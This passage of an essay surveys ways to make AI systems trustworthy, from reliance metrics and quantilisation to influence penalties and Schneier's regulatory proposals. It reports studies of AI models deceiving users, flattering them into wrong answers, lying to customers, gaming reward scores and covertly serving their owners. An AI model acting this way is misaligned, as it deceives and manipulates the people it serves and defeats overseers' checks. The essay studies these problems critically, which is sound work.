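For Jones and colleagues, "right" and "wrong" describe the adviser's record, and the difference of −10 is best read as no difference. People learned whom to trust only when somebody told them the answers, and even then they learned imperfectly. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question, although they had felt unsure about that question. Participants also could not tell whether the adviser had made mistakes or was deceiving them. The researchers had instructed the adviser, OpenAI's now-retired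 GPT-4.5, to argue for the wrong answers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice became more confident and less accurate. Paying them for correct answers only partly fixed this. Asking people how confident they feel would therefore not reveal the problem.

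A stricter version of the measure counts only cases where the person and the system disagree at first, because someone who already had the same answer may not be relying on the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios, which are how often people switch when they start out wrong and the system is right, and how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the system is wrong. Someone who switches in 45 of 50 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 10 of 40 of the second scores 0.9 and 0.25, which means they usually accept good advice but rarely resist bad advice.

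Like any measure, this one would become less reliable if companies optimised for it. A company could improve its figures by making its chatbot's mistakes look so silly that nobody believed them. The measure also needs correct answers, which nobody has for a quarrel between friends. And it covers only accuracy, so it would not detect a company selling what users tell its chatbot, however good the chatbot's advice.

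### Forbidding lies and broken promises

An agent that is prohibited from lying or breaking promises does not need a trust score. It first rules out every action that involves either, then chooses the best of what remains, so no gain can justify a betrayal, as with Sen's commitment. O'Neill (2019), in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, likewise treats truth-telling as a duty that only another duty of similar weight can limit.

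The agent will sometimes earn less, and may keep a promise that has become harmful unless its rules allow exceptions. It will also look for the best action its rules permit. Bookshop software that is forbidden to lie can avoid mentioning that it sells customer records. When Williams and colleagues filtered out their chatbot's false claims about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking.

Prohibitions have had mixed results in tests on fairly recent models. A flat ban on misreporting worked best in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, but many of Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a teammate break it. An instruction is weaker than a true prohibition because a language model can ignore it.

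Customers also can't count on a model to lie less to those who trust it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examined 11 models that lied to wary customers at least 20% of the time. Giving the customers more initial trust had little effect on how often the models lied, but a large effect on whether the lies succeeded. Customers who started with more trust also lost more of it.

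### Stopping at good enough

A satisficing agent stops searching when it finds an option that is good enough. If the bookshop software's target is $10,000 a month, it has no need to sell records when honest sales bring in $11,000, but it does when they bring in only $9,000. The owner gives up any income above the target and still has no guarantee of honesty, because the software has no preference between honest and dishonest ways of reaching it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because that would be an effective way to meet its target.

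Setting the minimum on whatever needs protecting may work better. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tried this with language models, pursuing a main goal while keeping secondary qualities such as harmlessness above a threshold. A similar threshold for honesty would reduce a system's incentive to game the honesty score, because points above the threshold would be worth nothing. The paper did not test trust, and its models are older than today's.

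### Choosing at random among ordinary actions

The MIRI announcement introduces a paper by Jessica Taylor on a more precise form of satisficing called quantilisation. The agent starts with a list of actions that people ordinarily take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

Suppose the list contains 1,000 equally common ways to run a bookshop. One of them, selling customers' records, brings in the most money but does $50,000 of harm, while the others do none.

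| How the agent chooses | Chance of selling records | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary action at random | 0.1% | $50 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | $500 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | $5,000 |
| The most profitable action | 100% | $50,000 |

Taylor proved that choosing at random from the top 10% of actions causes at most ten times the expected harm of choosing at random from the whole list. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, so it is useful when the objective omits trust. However, the agent usually passes over the best action, even when that action is harmless.

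The guarantee weakens as betrayals become more common on the list. If 5% of shops sell customer records and all of them rank in the top 10%, the agent will betray its customers half the time. The risk also builds up with repetition. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk on each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of betraying someone at least once. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, which is a serious weakness here because trust depends heavily on repeated dealings.

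A participant in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantiliser an open problem. But developers already use something close to one when they have a model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest. With ten answers, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, so Taylor's limit applies here too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that as the number of answers grew, the score kept rising while true quality rose and then collapsed. The paper offers a way to find the best stopping point, but it requires some measurements of true quality, and for trust those are the hardest measurements to get.

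### Penalties for influencing users

A designer could instead penalise a system for changing what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains why common training methods may encourage such changes. A person may object to dropping a friend, but approve after a chatbot has persuaded them to do it. Training the chatbot on the later approval rewards it for persuading people.

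*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that predicts how recommendations will change users' preferences and compares those changes with ones the designer considers safe, such as those that random recommendations would produce. In simulation, systems penalized for the difference produced changes closer to the safe ones. The method requires a model of how people choose, and the designer has to decide which changes are safe. A penalty on all influence would also discourage a chatbot from talking a user out of a fraud.

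Nobody appears to have tested such a penalty on a current chatbot, but some of the components it would need exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses one language model to monitor another during training, describe new ways it games its score, and add penalties for them. This could catch flattery that shows in a single reply, but not a slow change in how a user sees their friends.

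### Making services trustworthy by law

All of these methods work only if companies want to use them, and the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks most will not. In his talk *AI and Trust*, he contrasts trust in a friend with what he calls social trust, which rests on laws and security technology and amounts to reliability. People confuse the two when they think of a company as a friend, and companies encourage the confusion because they profit from it.

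Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse. An assistant that talks like a person and knows its user's moods will seem like a friend, but it may be a "double agent" that also works for its owner. A user can't tell whether it recommended a hotel because the hotel was the best choice or because the hotel paid. The friendly manner may matter less than Schneier fears, at least at first, since it made no difference in the trust game run by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. But a hidden payment would mislead users just as effectively if they knew the assistant was a service and not a friend.

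Schneier wants governments to require companies to disclose how they train and use AI, and to set penalties large enough to make honesty more profitable than deception. He thinks these laws should apply to the companies, because people are responsible for what their systems do. In a shorter essay, he says personal assistants need "more than just regulation". He wants the companies behind them to have a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that lawyers and doctors have to act in a client's best interests. He also wants public AI models, built with public accountability, to compete with private companies' models.

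### Why regulation may not be enough

How well a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks it is to get caught. If secretly favouring some hotels earns $1 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make this unprofitable. A smaller fine is just a business expense, and the day-care centres in Haifa suggest that it could even make matters worse. Governments can also betray trust. Robodebt was unlawful from the start but continued for years.

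O'Neill warns that accountability can damage what it is supposed to protect. Regulators who judge schools by exam results give teachers a reason to neglect everything else, and staff required to tick boxes watch "the boxes and not the patient". She makes the same complaint about university metrics in *Onora O’Neill*, an interview in Times Higher Education. A law requiring AI companies to reach a certain trust score would repeat the mistake.

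She also observes that public trust fell during decades in which governments strengthened accountability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by her own argument polls don't show whether institutions have become less trustworthy. She argues more usefully that disclosure helps only if people can use it. A 200-page report on how a company trained its chatbot won't help a customer decide whether to believe what the chatbot says about a hotel. A regulator could publish how often users follow each chatbot's advice when it is right and when it is wrong, though companies would then have a reason to game that figure too.

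A fiduciary duty protects the client, but much of the damage that concerns Kuipers falls on other people. An AI assistant that faithfully serves a landlord may exploit the tenants. Lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients, and AI companies would need some similar duty to people who never use their products.
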